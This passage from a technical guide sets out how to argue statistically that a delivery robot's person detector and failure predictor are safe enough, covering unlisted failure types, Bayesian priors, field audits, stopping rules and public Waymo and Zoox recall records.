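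Koopman has since become more doubtful about fixes. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he notes that retraining does not always work and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He also argues that developers should aim to catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, rather than try to catch them all. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that, if they can reach it at all. A pavement robot at walking pace has an easier task, but its developer still has to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

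### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets a developer count evidence from before the trial. The developer expresses existing knowledge about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the trial's results. When a trial contains few failures or none, the prior can largely determine the answer. Betschinske and colleagues note that a flat prior leads to the same requirement as the event-free formula, 300,000 hours for the robot's full criterion. For the same robot and evidence, Jeffreys' prior, which many statisticians also regard as uninformative, would lower the requirement to about 192,000 hours.

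Conservative Bayesian inference limits the assessor's freedom in choosing a prior. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the assessor states only the part of the prior that evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence in the safety claim that any of them gives after the trial. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that filling in the rest of the prior with unsupported assumptions can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

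Suppose that, before the trial, the developer has confidence θ that unlisted types cause at most ε = 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ unflagged misses per hour, a tenth of the allowance b. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a trial without failures supports it least. It puts the rest just above b, where an unacceptable robot is most likely to get through the trial. After T hours without an unflagged miss from an unlisted cause, the confidence that the rate is within the allowance is at least

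θ × e^(−εT) / [θ × e^(−εT) + (1 − θ) × e^(−bT)].

| Confidence before the trial | Hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,090,000 |
| 80% | 577,000 |
| 90% | 277,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90% prior confidence, the trial is about a quarter of its original length. With 95%, the developer needs no trial and the claim rests entirely on the prior, so a reviewer should examine the prior as closely as any test result. High scores on the manufactured set cannot justify it, because they cover only the listed failure types. The Good–Turing estimate cannot justify it either, because at 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ it is almost eight times the target ε. A long record from an earlier robot with the same sensors might support the prior, but Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes to a system can make earlier experience unrepresentative.

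If the robot has one miss during the trial, the worst prior can put θ at a rate of zero, which the miss rules out, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the developer must also justify a lower limit on the rate. The formula also assumes independent results. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where one success makes another more likely, as when a robot drives the same quiet street every day.

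The log also has to record what kind of error occurred, because four errors by the delivery robot could mean four unnecessary stops or four people whom neither model noticed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that either allows or overrides a vehicle's planned action, much like a failure predictor with its fallback. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two misses, which a coarse log might record only as four errors. They found that conclusions from such logs could be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tried to use the data conservatively.

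False alarms are also difficult to identify, because a safe outcome after a stop does not show that the stop was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from the recording what the robot would have done if it had not stopped. Salako and Muhammad treat the labels from these reconstructions as correct and leave the uncertainty in them to other work.

### Withholding whole types

So far, the calculations have assumed that the predictor flags none of the misses from unlisted types. It probably flags some, and the developer can estimate how many by pretending that a known type is unknown. This means removing every example of one type from the training data, retraining the predictor, fixing its threshold and testing it on the type it has never seen. The developer then repeats the procedure for each of the other types. Suppose the six conditions in the robot's trace table give these results:

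| Withheld type | Flagged with the type in training | Flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet lens | 95% | 85% |
| Low sun, wet pavement | 95% | 70% |
| Busy pavement | 90% | 45% |
| Glass beside the person | 93% | 40% |
| Person partly behind street furniture | 90% | 35% |
| Poncho, costume or large load | 90% | 20% |

In this example, the predictor works fairly well on new kinds of image damage, because the kinds resemble one another. It does much worse when the image is clear but the scene itself is difficult. The average without training is 49%, but the developer has no reason to expect the next unlisted type to be average. Using the lowest figure, 20%, reduces the estimate for unseen causes from 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

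Even the lowest of the six scores is not a safe limit, because a new type from the same pool would have a one in seven chance of scoring below it. With 19 withheld types, the chance would be one in 20.

Published experiments come close to this test but do not quite run it. Becker and colleagues in effect withheld a failure type when they trained their degradation monitor without synthetic weather, but the monitor does not predict missed people. The FailureGen team excluded the drop during transport from its score, although it would have been a natural test of the detector on an unlisted failure.

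A more basic weakness is that somebody thought of every withheld type. People tend to think of conditions that are easy to describe and reproduce, and these may also be easier for a predictor to flag. The engineers also knew about the types when they chose the predictor's inputs and design, so the types still influence the predictor after their images are removed from the training data. Related types can leak information too, so withholding rain while keeping snow in the training data tests very little. It is better to withhold all weather types together.

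The 12 causes that appeared once in the log are a better sample, because they came from the street. Suppose the developer trains the predictor without them and it then flags five of the 12 failures. The other seven were both new and unflagged, so by the Good–Turing reasoning there is a 7 / 500 = 1.4% chance that the next miss will be too. This gives 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ such misses per hour, with a rough 95% upper limit of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Both figures are within the allowance, though they still rely on the assumption that minor and dangerous failures share causes.

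### Protection that does not depend on the list

The developer can also reduce the harm from unlisted failures without knowing what they are. Koopman describes a complex "doer" that drives and a simple "checker", written as conventional software, that stops the doer whenever it leaves a region known to be safe. On the delivery robot, the checker could use a short-range distance sensor and stop the robot for anything solid within the braking distance. It would not need to recognise a person, so it would still stop for someone whose costume confuses the detector.

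The benefit depends on how often both sensors fail for the same reason. Suppose the distance sensor overlooks 1% of people. If its failures were independent of the camera's, it would reduce the 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ risk from unseen causes by a factor of 100. If 20% of those causes disable both sensors, for example because mud covers both, the risk falls only by a factor of five, to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. According to the company, the Chicago shelter collision involved this kind of shared failure.

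Betschinske and colleagues describe a binomial model for this, which assumes that sensor errors are independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence. The beta-binomial model is the safer choice unless the developer has evidence of independence. With a shared share of only 10%, even the distribution-free bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ would fall to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, within the allowance. But the shared share among unseen causes is an assumption that tests on known causes can only partly support.

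Lowering the robot's speed gives the detector more time to find a person and makes an impact less likely to injure. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance from about 1.3 metres to 0.3. If a person is 3 metres ahead, the detector then has about 2.4 seconds to find them before it is too late to stop, instead of 0.8. This gives short misses time to end, whatever caused them, but doesn't help a person whom the detector never recognises. If one unflagged miss in 40 causes an injury at the lower speed, instead of one in ten, the same tolerated injury rate allows 4 × 10⁻⁵ unflagged misses per hour instead of 10⁻⁵. The developer would need evidence for the new ratio, and a simple speed limiter that the learned software cannot override.

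A narrower ODD removes both listed and unlisted failures. If the robot stays indoors in severe conditions, the rate of listed failures falls from 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of the remaining operation. The allowance for unlisted failures almost doubles, to 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the event-free trial needed to support it falls from a million hours to about 520,000. The robot should recognise the ODD boundary without relying on its camera, for instance by using a rain gauge, the clock and a map. Excluding bad weather will not prevent failures unrelated to weather, such as a miss caused by someone carrying a mirror.

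Remote assistance is less useful than it appears against misses that the robot does not flag. Koopman argues that robotaxis cannot currently operate in general use without remote human help, and that the vehicle has to detect when it needs that help. A robot that neither detects a person nor flags the failure will not request help. Remote assistants can also be wrong. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which a robotaxi improperly passed a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs showing. A remote assistant triggered the incident after being asked whether the stopped vehicle was a school bus with active signals.

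### Stating the allowance

The safety case should present the allowance as an assumption with a stated basis, so that a reviewer can challenge it. For the delivery robot, the entry could read:

- **Claim:** Failure types that are not on the dated list cause at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour within the current ODD.
- **Estimate:** 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, with a rough 95% upper limit of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.
- **Basis:** 500 logged failures, with 12 causes that appeared once. A predictor trained without those 12 failures flagged five of them.
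- **Assumptions:** Minor and dangerous failures share causes, the log represents the robot's routes and seasons, and the entries are independent. The team defined "cause" before it classified the log.
- **Without assumptions about the distribution of causes:** The upper bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ if the predictor flags none of the unseen types, which does not meet the claim.
- **Additional protection:** A distance sensor stops the robot for solid objects. The estimate takes no credit for it.
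- **Validity:** The estimate applies to the named detector and predictor versions, and the developer will revise it with failures found in service.

The entry includes the bound that fails, because a reviewer who sees only the estimate could mistake it for a guarantee. If the reviewer rejects the assumption about minor and dangerous failures, the 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ no longer supports the claim. The developer then has to show how much the distance sensor contributes, restrict the robot's operation or collect the million hours.

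## Using field failures to correct the claim

Once the robots are in service, field failures test the coverage claim under conditions that no developer chose. The most informative failures are those where the detector misses a person and the predictor raises no flag, but these are also the hardest to find. When the predictor does raise a flag, the robot stops and logs the reason. After an unflagged miss, the log looks normal and has no record of an encounter, because the detector never reported the person.

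### Finding misses that leave no alarm

Suppose the company runs 50 delivery robots for three months, or 37,500 hours. The detector misses 1,000 people, mostly for a few frames, and the predictor flags 800 of these misses, a catch rate of 80%. If the robots upload recordings only when the predictor raises a flag, the developer receives only those 800 misses, and the catch rate appears to be 100%. Complaints from passers-by might reveal ten of the other 200, which would lower the apparent rate only to 99% (800 out of 810). Retraining on these uploads won't correct the problem, because they mostly contain failures that the predictor already flags.

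A random audit removes this bias, provided that the developer picks stretches of driving at random times and not from the encounters that the detector reported. Watching 5% of the unflagged driving should reveal about 10 of the 200 unflagged misses. Dividing 10 by 0.05 gives an estimate of 200 misses, which implies a catch rate of 80%. With only ten misses observed, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 68% to 89%. Watching 5% of 37,500 hours at normal playback speed would also take one person roughly a year.

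Comparing the camera system with another sensor is a cheaper way to find misses. The robot's short-range distance sensor can save a clip whenever it detects something about the size of a person where the camera system reported nothing. Suppose these clips contain 140 unflagged misses, including seven of the ten that the audit found. The method then finds about 70% of unflagged misses, and 140 / 0.7 gives the same total of 200. It cannot find a miss that affected both sensors, such as one caused by mud on the robot's front, so the audit has to continue. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, mentions a related safeguard in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A separate system on its vehicles detects impacts and alerts remote staff to investigate. This works even if the vehicle has lost track of the person, but only after contact.

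Offline relabelling uses a larger, slower model to process the recordings afterwards. This model can use later frames, so if a person becomes visible at 2 metres, it can trace them back to the frames at 5 metres in which the detector missed them. It may miss the same things as the detector if both were trained on similar photographs, so people should label the audit sample without seeing the model's output.

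In shadow running, a second version of the detector processes the camera images without controlling the robot, and the robot saves the moments when the two versions disagree. This is a convenient way to try out an update, but the version in control still decides where the robot goes, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the new version decided when to stop and start.

The last source of field failures is reports from people outside the company. The school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to document 23 cases of driverless Waymo taxis illegally passing them (Education Week, 2026). The regulator, NHTSA, opened its first investigation of the problem after a media report of a single incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA judged from the accumulated mileage that similar incidents had likely happened before. A robot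 company should likewise treat an outside report as a sign that the failure has probably happened before. However, public reports can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people notice a collision far more often than they notice a robot that failed to see them and happened to miss.

### Sorting each failure into one of four outcomes

The developer then asks three questions about each failure, in this order:

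1. Was the robot outside its ODD at the time? The ODD text in force that day decides.
2. If it was inside, did the dated list include the condition, with manufactured failures that had passed the fidelity check?
3. If so, did the predictor flag the failure?

Whoever answers the first two questions should not yet know the answer to the third, because knowing it would tempt them to describe an unflagged miss as something unusual. A listed condition counts here as unlisted if the set contains no accepted manufactured failures for it, and so no evidence about it. Rain became such a condition when the developer removed the drawn streaks.

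| Outcome | Robot example | Part of the claim it damages | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, made and flagged | Person on a wet pavement against a low sun | None by itself; too many of them damage the exposure weights | Exposure and miss rate for the condition |
| Listed and made, but not flagged | Person seen through condensation on the lens | Fidelity, if there are more than predicted | Fidelity check, catch rate and the sum |
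| Inside the ODD, not on the list | Person lying on the pavement after a fall | The list and the bound on the remainder | The search for conditions, new failures, the allowance |
| Outside the ODD | Snow that begins during a delivery | The limits within which all four parts hold | Tests of whether the robot recognises the boundary |

When the detector misses something in low sun, the predictor flags the glare and the robot stops, as expected in the safety case. Suppose the developer expected 40 such misses in three months and the fleet has 90. All 90 ended safely, but either the robots meet these conditions more often than the developer assumed or the detector does worse in them. The developer can tell which from the sun's position and the rain gauge.

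A single unflagged miss in a listed condition proves little, because the calculation for the robot already includes a 5% rate of overlooked misses in severe conditions. A pattern of unflagged misses matters more. Suppose the predictor flagged 55 of 57 wet-lens misses with drops on the glass, but only two of six with condensation. The pooled rate of 57 of 63, or 90%, hides this difference. All the manufactured failures came from a spray bottle, so the developer has to split the wet-lens value into one for drops and one for condensation, produce failures with real condensation, and repeat the fidelity check on them.

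The failure involving the fallen person weakens the claim more. The distance sensor stopped the robot, but the camera image was sharp and well lit, so the predictor had no blur or glare to detect. The robot's grid has no attribute for posture, the same omission as in the 2020 road taxonomy. Adding one with three values (upright, sitting or crouching, and lying) increases the number of combinations from 720 to 2,160. If the set covered 456 cells and everyone in it was upright, coverage drops from 63% to 21%. The developer also has to revise the Good–Turing estimate because the log now contains another cause that nobody had listed.

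Snow is outside the ODD, and the robot was supposed to recognise it and stop. Its unheated rain gauge registered nothing because the snow was dry. The miss that followed doesn't count against the list or the predictor's catch rate, but it shows that the sum was incomplete. If the robots spent one hour in 1,000 in snow and had one unflagged miss per 100 hours there, those misses alone would account for the entire 10⁻⁵ per hour that the criterion allows.

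### What the public record shows about Zoox and Waymo

Before sorting a failure, the developer has to know that it was a perception failure. Software for an automated vehicle usually perceives what is around it, predicts what other road users will do, and plans its own movements. Evidence about a person detector does not cover errors in prediction or planning. Recall filings, which manufacturers write themselves, don't always separate the three kinds of error.

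In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes an event on 20 June 2026. An empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it as it reversed. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind, recalled all 105 vehicles, and released new software on 15 July.

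Zoox wrote that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", but the field for the cause is blank, so the record does not show whether perception or planning failed. According to the record, the update improved an "existing capability" for handling smoke. Zoox apparently already knew about smoke, so a gap in its list of conditions is less likely than a gap in its tests or in the software's response. One event in a small fleet may also belong to a more common type. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US auto safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

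Waymo issued a recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs in April 2026 and drove past them, which suggests a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure, so the report does not establish whether perception failed in these seven cases.

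Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all the affected cars had new software. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then released an update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three more entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the second recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, and that the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The description Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, again covers both perception and response.

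The record on the original school-bus fault is clearer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or began stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Since the cars had responded to the bus, perception had probably worked. A software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how Waymo's cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that, the prediction software wrongly classed the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the planning software moved the car off in response. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

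Incidents continued after the fix. In the Austin case of 12 January 2026, almost two months later, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. The US accident investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), shows that the car was the first vehicle to stop and drove on only after the assistant replied. The assistant made the direct error, but the car's request for help suggests that the software had low confidence in its interpretation of the camera images. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another pass on 25 March.

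In November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, a review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, and it has not yet determined their causes, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The record therefore does not show whether perception, prediction or planning failed in these later incidents as a group. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and the regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

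"Most" is hard to interpret without a rate. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the query came almost a year after the fix. If the count runs up to the query, the fix could have cut the monthly rate by three-quarters and still left more incidents after it than before. Judging the fix would require the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after.

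A vehicle can also fail in the field after detecting a hazard correctly, as in a Waymo recall over flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on 20 April 2026 a car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The delivery robot would fail in the same way if it raised a correct flag and then only slowed down. That failure would leave the coverage claim intact, but the developer would have to repair the fallback.

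### What a repair proves

After a field failure, a developer often rebuilds the scene in a simulator, varies it, retrains the detector and tests it on the variants. Suppose the developer turns the recording of the fallen person into 500 synthetic variants with different coats, light and distances, and the retrained detector finds the person in 490 of them. This is good evidence about the known case, but the detector may still miss someone sitting against a wall, because every variant shows an adult lying flat across a pavement, as the recording did.

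Waymo's school-bus repair was similarly narrow. It stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the way. NHTSA asked about the cars' performance around stopped school buses in general in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and the January incident had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The entries into closed lanes also look related, with ramp signs in April, cones in May and more closed lanes in the autumn. The public filings don't include entries per mile, so the earlier repairs may have helped without solving the whole problem.

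The delivery robot's developer can test for relatives directly:

1. Before the repair, write down the suspected mechanism, such as "the detector relies on an upright outline".
2. Ask someone outside the repair team to list situations that share the mechanism but not the scene, and to film them with volunteers. The repair team doesn't see this material.
3. Run the old and new detectors on the variants, on the relatives, and on a control group of difficult cases that the repair should not affect.
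4. Credit the repair only for the groups that reach a target set in advance.

With a target of showing that the detector finds at least 85% of people, at 95% confidence, the results might look like this:

| Test group | Old detector finds | New detector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic variants of the recorded scene | 20 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Lying in other positions and places | 9 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
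| Sitting, kneeling or crouching | 24 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Upright, in severe listed conditions | 1,860 of 2,000 | 1,780 of 2,000 |

The repair generalises to people lying down, since 57 of 60 supports a rate of at least 87%, but not to people sitting or crouching, who stay on the list as an open problem. The last row gives a reason to reject this version altogether, because misses of upright people rose from 140 to 220. If the miss rate in severe conditions on the street rose in the same proportion, the robot's listed failures would go from 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That would leave 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for unlisted types, less than the current estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

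Developers also point to the time since a failure last occurred. For example, in a 2025 recall document published by NHTSA, Zoox stated that two issues had not occurred again after 28 April 2024. How much this proves depends on how much driving has been done since then and how common the failure was before. If a failure used to occur once every 10,000 hours on average, there would be a 37% chance of no recurrence in the next 10,000 hours even if the repair did nothing. Over 30,000 hours, the chance would be 5%.

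### How much evidence survives a change

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning a model changes its weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. Much of the evidence for the delivery robot remains valid, however, because it isn't about the model. Exposure data describe the street, and stored recordings show what the camera captured there.

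| Change | Still valid | Rerun on stored recordings | Collect again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor threshold | List, exposure, detector's miss rates | Flags, using stored scores | Usually nothing |
| Predictor retrained | List, exposure, detector's miss rates | Every catch rate, including those for withheld types | Real misses, if the old ones went into training |
| Detector retrained | List, exposure | Every miss rate and catch rate | Real misses, where too few of the old ones remain |
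| New camera or lens | Exposure to weather, light and people | Nothing that counts as final evidence | All images and fidelity pairs; new lens effects for the list |
| Higher speed | List, exposure on the same routes | Which misses left no room to stop | Staged approaches at the new speed |
| Narrower ODD | Results for the remaining cells | Nothing | Tests at the new boundary; exposure shares |
| Wider ODD | Results for the old cells | Nothing | Everything for the new cells; exposure shares |

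Any change to the detector, predictor or camera restarts the count of event-free hours, except for any credit that a justified prior allows.

A component can need new tests even when nobody has changed it. The Waymo feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses existed before August 2025, but it caused the school-bus fault only after the company changed the predictions it uses. Similarly, the delivery robot's failure predictor needs new tests after a detector update, even if the predictor's code is identical, because the new detector will miss different people.

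Replaying recordings through a new detector lets the developer reuse some of the evidence for the old detector's miss rate. The new detector's miss rate is at most the old rate plus the rate at which it misses people whom the old one found. If the developer replays 300,000 encounters in clear conditions and finds no such new misses, their rate is below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. The miss rate in clear conditions could therefore have risen from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. If the predictor's catch rates stay the same, listed failures alone could then reach 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is just over the criterion and leaves no room for unlisted types. With 1.5 million replayed encounters and no new misses, listed failures come to at most about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶. That leaves 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ for unlisted types, more than their estimated rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ but less than its upper limit of 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Fifty robots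 would need more than six years to record 1.5 million clear encounters, which is a good reason to share recordings between fleets with the same camera and never to delete them.

### Indicators and stopping rules

Dangerous unflagged misses are too rare to serve as the main warning that the claim is wrong. A fleet of 50 robots operates 150,000 hours a year and would average 1.5 such misses a year at the criterion's limit. Even four in one year could be bad luck, since a fleet at that limit has about a 7% chance of four or more. The developer also needs indicators that show a problem earlier, with thresholds set before the robots go into service.

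| Indicator | Predicted | Review | Restrict or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New failure types per 100 sorted failures | About 2.4 | 5 | 6 or more |
| Flagged misses out of 60, severe conditions | 57 | 54 or 55 | 53 or fewer |
| Share of encounters in severe conditions | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Unflagged misses that left no room to stop | 1.3 a year | Any | A repeat after a repair |

The first threshold comes from the failure log, in which 2.4% of failures had causes that appeared only once. If that share still holds, about 4% of batches of 100 failures would contain six or more new types. Even if the share doubled, a batch of 100 would reach six only about one time in three, so the developer should look at several batches together. The failures must also come from the audit and the other methods above, in known proportions. A batch of flagged uploads would contain few new types for the same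 reason that it shows a catch rate of 100%.

A predictor that still catches 95% of misses would flag 53 or fewer out of 60 about 3% of the time, while one whose catch rate had dropped to 85% would do so about 82% of the time. The developer needs a separate threshold for each group of conditions, because the average catch rate could stay at 93% while the rate for one condition collapsed. These misses are mostly brief, so the comparison still assumes that brief and dangerous misses are similar.

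Listed failures account for 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the upper limit for unlisted ones is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ before the total reaches the criterion. Each extra percentage point of encounters in severe conditions adds about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, so the share of such encounters can rise by only 0.4 of a percentage point. The developer should apply this exposure threshold to each season, because a yearly average could hide a winter in which the fleet exceeded the criterion for three months.

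The part of the claim that failed determines which operations have to stop. If the catch rate falls in severe conditions, the robots can stay indoors in those conditions and continue working in others. Ullrich and colleagues give this kind of restriction as one of two options when an assumption turns out to be false. The other is to change the method. Waymo restricted operation in this way when it kept its cars off freeways. If new failure types appear at a high rate, nobody knows which conditions to exclude, so the whole fleet has to slow down or stop until the developer has a new estimate for the remainder.

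Some events should stop operation without waiting for a threshold:

- An injury, or an unflagged miss that left no room to stop, if the developer cannot explain it within a day. The stop covers every condition that the developer cannot rule out as the cause.
- The same type of failure after a repair. The developer's account of the cause was then probably wrong or incomplete.
- Operation outside the ODD that the robot did not recognise. After the snow incident, the robots should stay in whenever the forecast includes snow.
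- An interruption of the random audit for more than a month, since the catch rates would then have no unbiased source.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking road rules. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Whether or not Waymo was right, a rule for stopping is easier to defend if the company wrote it before the first incident. The rule should name the person who can stop the fleet, who should not also be responsible for deliveries, and set the conditions for restarting. After the fallen-person failure, the fleet would restart only once the failure had been added to the list as a new row, the repaired detector had passed the tests on relatives and controls, and the updated sum still met the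 criterion.

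## Writing the argument and reviewing it

Reviewers rarely see the staged approaches, the generator or the failure log. They read a written argument that this work makes the robot acceptably safe, and a vague sentence in it can hide a gap that would be obvious in the data.

### A claim that evidence can contradict

No evidence can support the sentence "the set covers operational failures". If one field failure outside the set is enough to refute it, it is almost certainly false. If no field failure could refute it, it tells the reviewer nothing. The delivery robot's developer could write this instead:

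> For ODD version 1.2, detector 4.1 and predictor 2.3, the failure set includes, for every condition on the list dated 1 March, manufactured failures that passed the fidelity check. In degraded and in severe conditions, the predictor flags real misses at a rate no more than eight percentage points below its rate on manufactured misses, with 95% confidence for each of the two groups of conditions. The developer allows 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour for failure types not on the list.

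This claim sounds weaker, but a reviewer can check every part of it. If the predictor flagged only 45 of the next 60 real misses in severe conditions, the second sentence would very probably be false. A new detector version suspends the claim until the developer repeats the tests. The last sentence allows for some field failures outside the set, so these count against the claim only when there are too many.

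### The delivery robot's argument in full

The top claim is that, within ODD version 1.2, the robot keeps driving towards an undetected person at most once in 100,000 hours. Four sub-claims support it in the version of the argument that the developer submits before the fleet enters service.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list contains the triggering conditions that a competent search would find | The 720-cell grid, four kinds of analysis, and street logs in which every condition fits a cell | The logged routes and seasons resemble the rest of the ODD | The analysts pictured only people who were upright |
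| The manufactured failures affect both models as real ones do | Paired checks in each condition, such as 57 of 60 real misses flagged in low sun | Volunteers resemble passers-by | One method of making failures, such as a spray bottle, stands for several mechanisms |
| Each result counts in proportion to exposure | Weather records, the sun's position on each route, and encounter logs | Routes and pedestrian numbers stay the same | Severe conditions make up 6% of encounters instead of 3% |
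| Unlisted types stay within the allowance | 500 logged failures, of which 12 had causes that appeared once | Minor and dangerous misses share causes | New causes are several times as common among long misses |

The first two defeaters came true in service, with the person lying on the pavement and the condensation on the lens.

Someone still has to show that the four sub-claims together imply the top claim. The developer's best estimates add up to 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ unflagged misses per hour, including unlisted types, which meets the criterion of 10⁻⁵. But several estimates come from small samples. Flagging 57 of 60 real misses in severe conditions supports, with 95% confidence, only a flagging rate of at least 87%. Suppose the predictor also flagged 108 of 120 misses in degraded conditions, which supports a rate of at least 84%, and there were no misses in 300,000 clear encounters, which supports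 a miss rate below 10⁻⁵. With these bounds and the upper limit for unlisted types, the total is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the criterion.

The developer could collect thousands more real misses or narrow the ODD, but it would be easier to take credit for the distance sensor, which the argument has left out so far. Suppose the sensor stopped the robot in 45 of 60 staged misses, which supports a stopping rate of at least 64%. If it stops the robot at least that often when the predictor raises no flag, the robot drives on after at most 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. The margin has to cover errors in the inputs that are still estimates, such as the detector's miss rate in severe conditions.

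The calculation now contains five bounds, each with 95% confidence, so it guarantees only 75% confidence in the total. Guaranteeing 95% would take five bounds at 99% each.

### Published arguments for learned perception

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give the closest published counterpart to the robot's argument. They start with a limit on how often misperception may cause a crash, and divide it among the known hazards. A separate claim limits the crashes that fit none of these hazards. For each hazard, they calculate

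exposure to the scenario × misperception rate × crash rate given the misperception.

They split the misperception rate further by conditions such as weather and crowding, weight each condition by how often it occurs, and suggest using CV-HAZOP to find the conditions.

Their worked example is a car with a lidar detector approaching a stopped vehicle. By their analysis, the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a crash. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine missed frames, and the car must then go another five frames, or half a second, without braking. They measured the detector's misses on real recordings from KITTI.

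| Scenes | Frames tested | Frames missed | 99% upper bound | Bound on at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes. But after weighting by exposure, these scenes account for 89% of the total bound, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Bounds show the developer which data to collect next, which is a good reason to use them in a safety case.

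The last column assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this is wrong for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If every missed car were missed in every frame, the bound for ordinary scenes would be 6.7%, almost 6,000 times as high. Even if misses were independent, their figures would allow one crash in about 125 hours of city driving, so the example illustrates the method but could not justify putting the car on the road.

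Their case study leaves the limit for unlisted hazards as an unspecified variable. They mention a possible basis for it, an American list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and so leaves 0.6%. Using this figure would assume that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers, but a detector can fail where a person would not. They used simulation only to work out how many missed frames are dangerous, not to produce the sensor data.

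#### The BSI example

Synthetic images have a larger part in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). This worked example from BSI applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to a traffic sign detector. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must look for dataset gaps that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, write dataset requirements to address them, and trace those requirements to the safety requirements. If the system meets a safety requirement for only part of its input space, developers must report this to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

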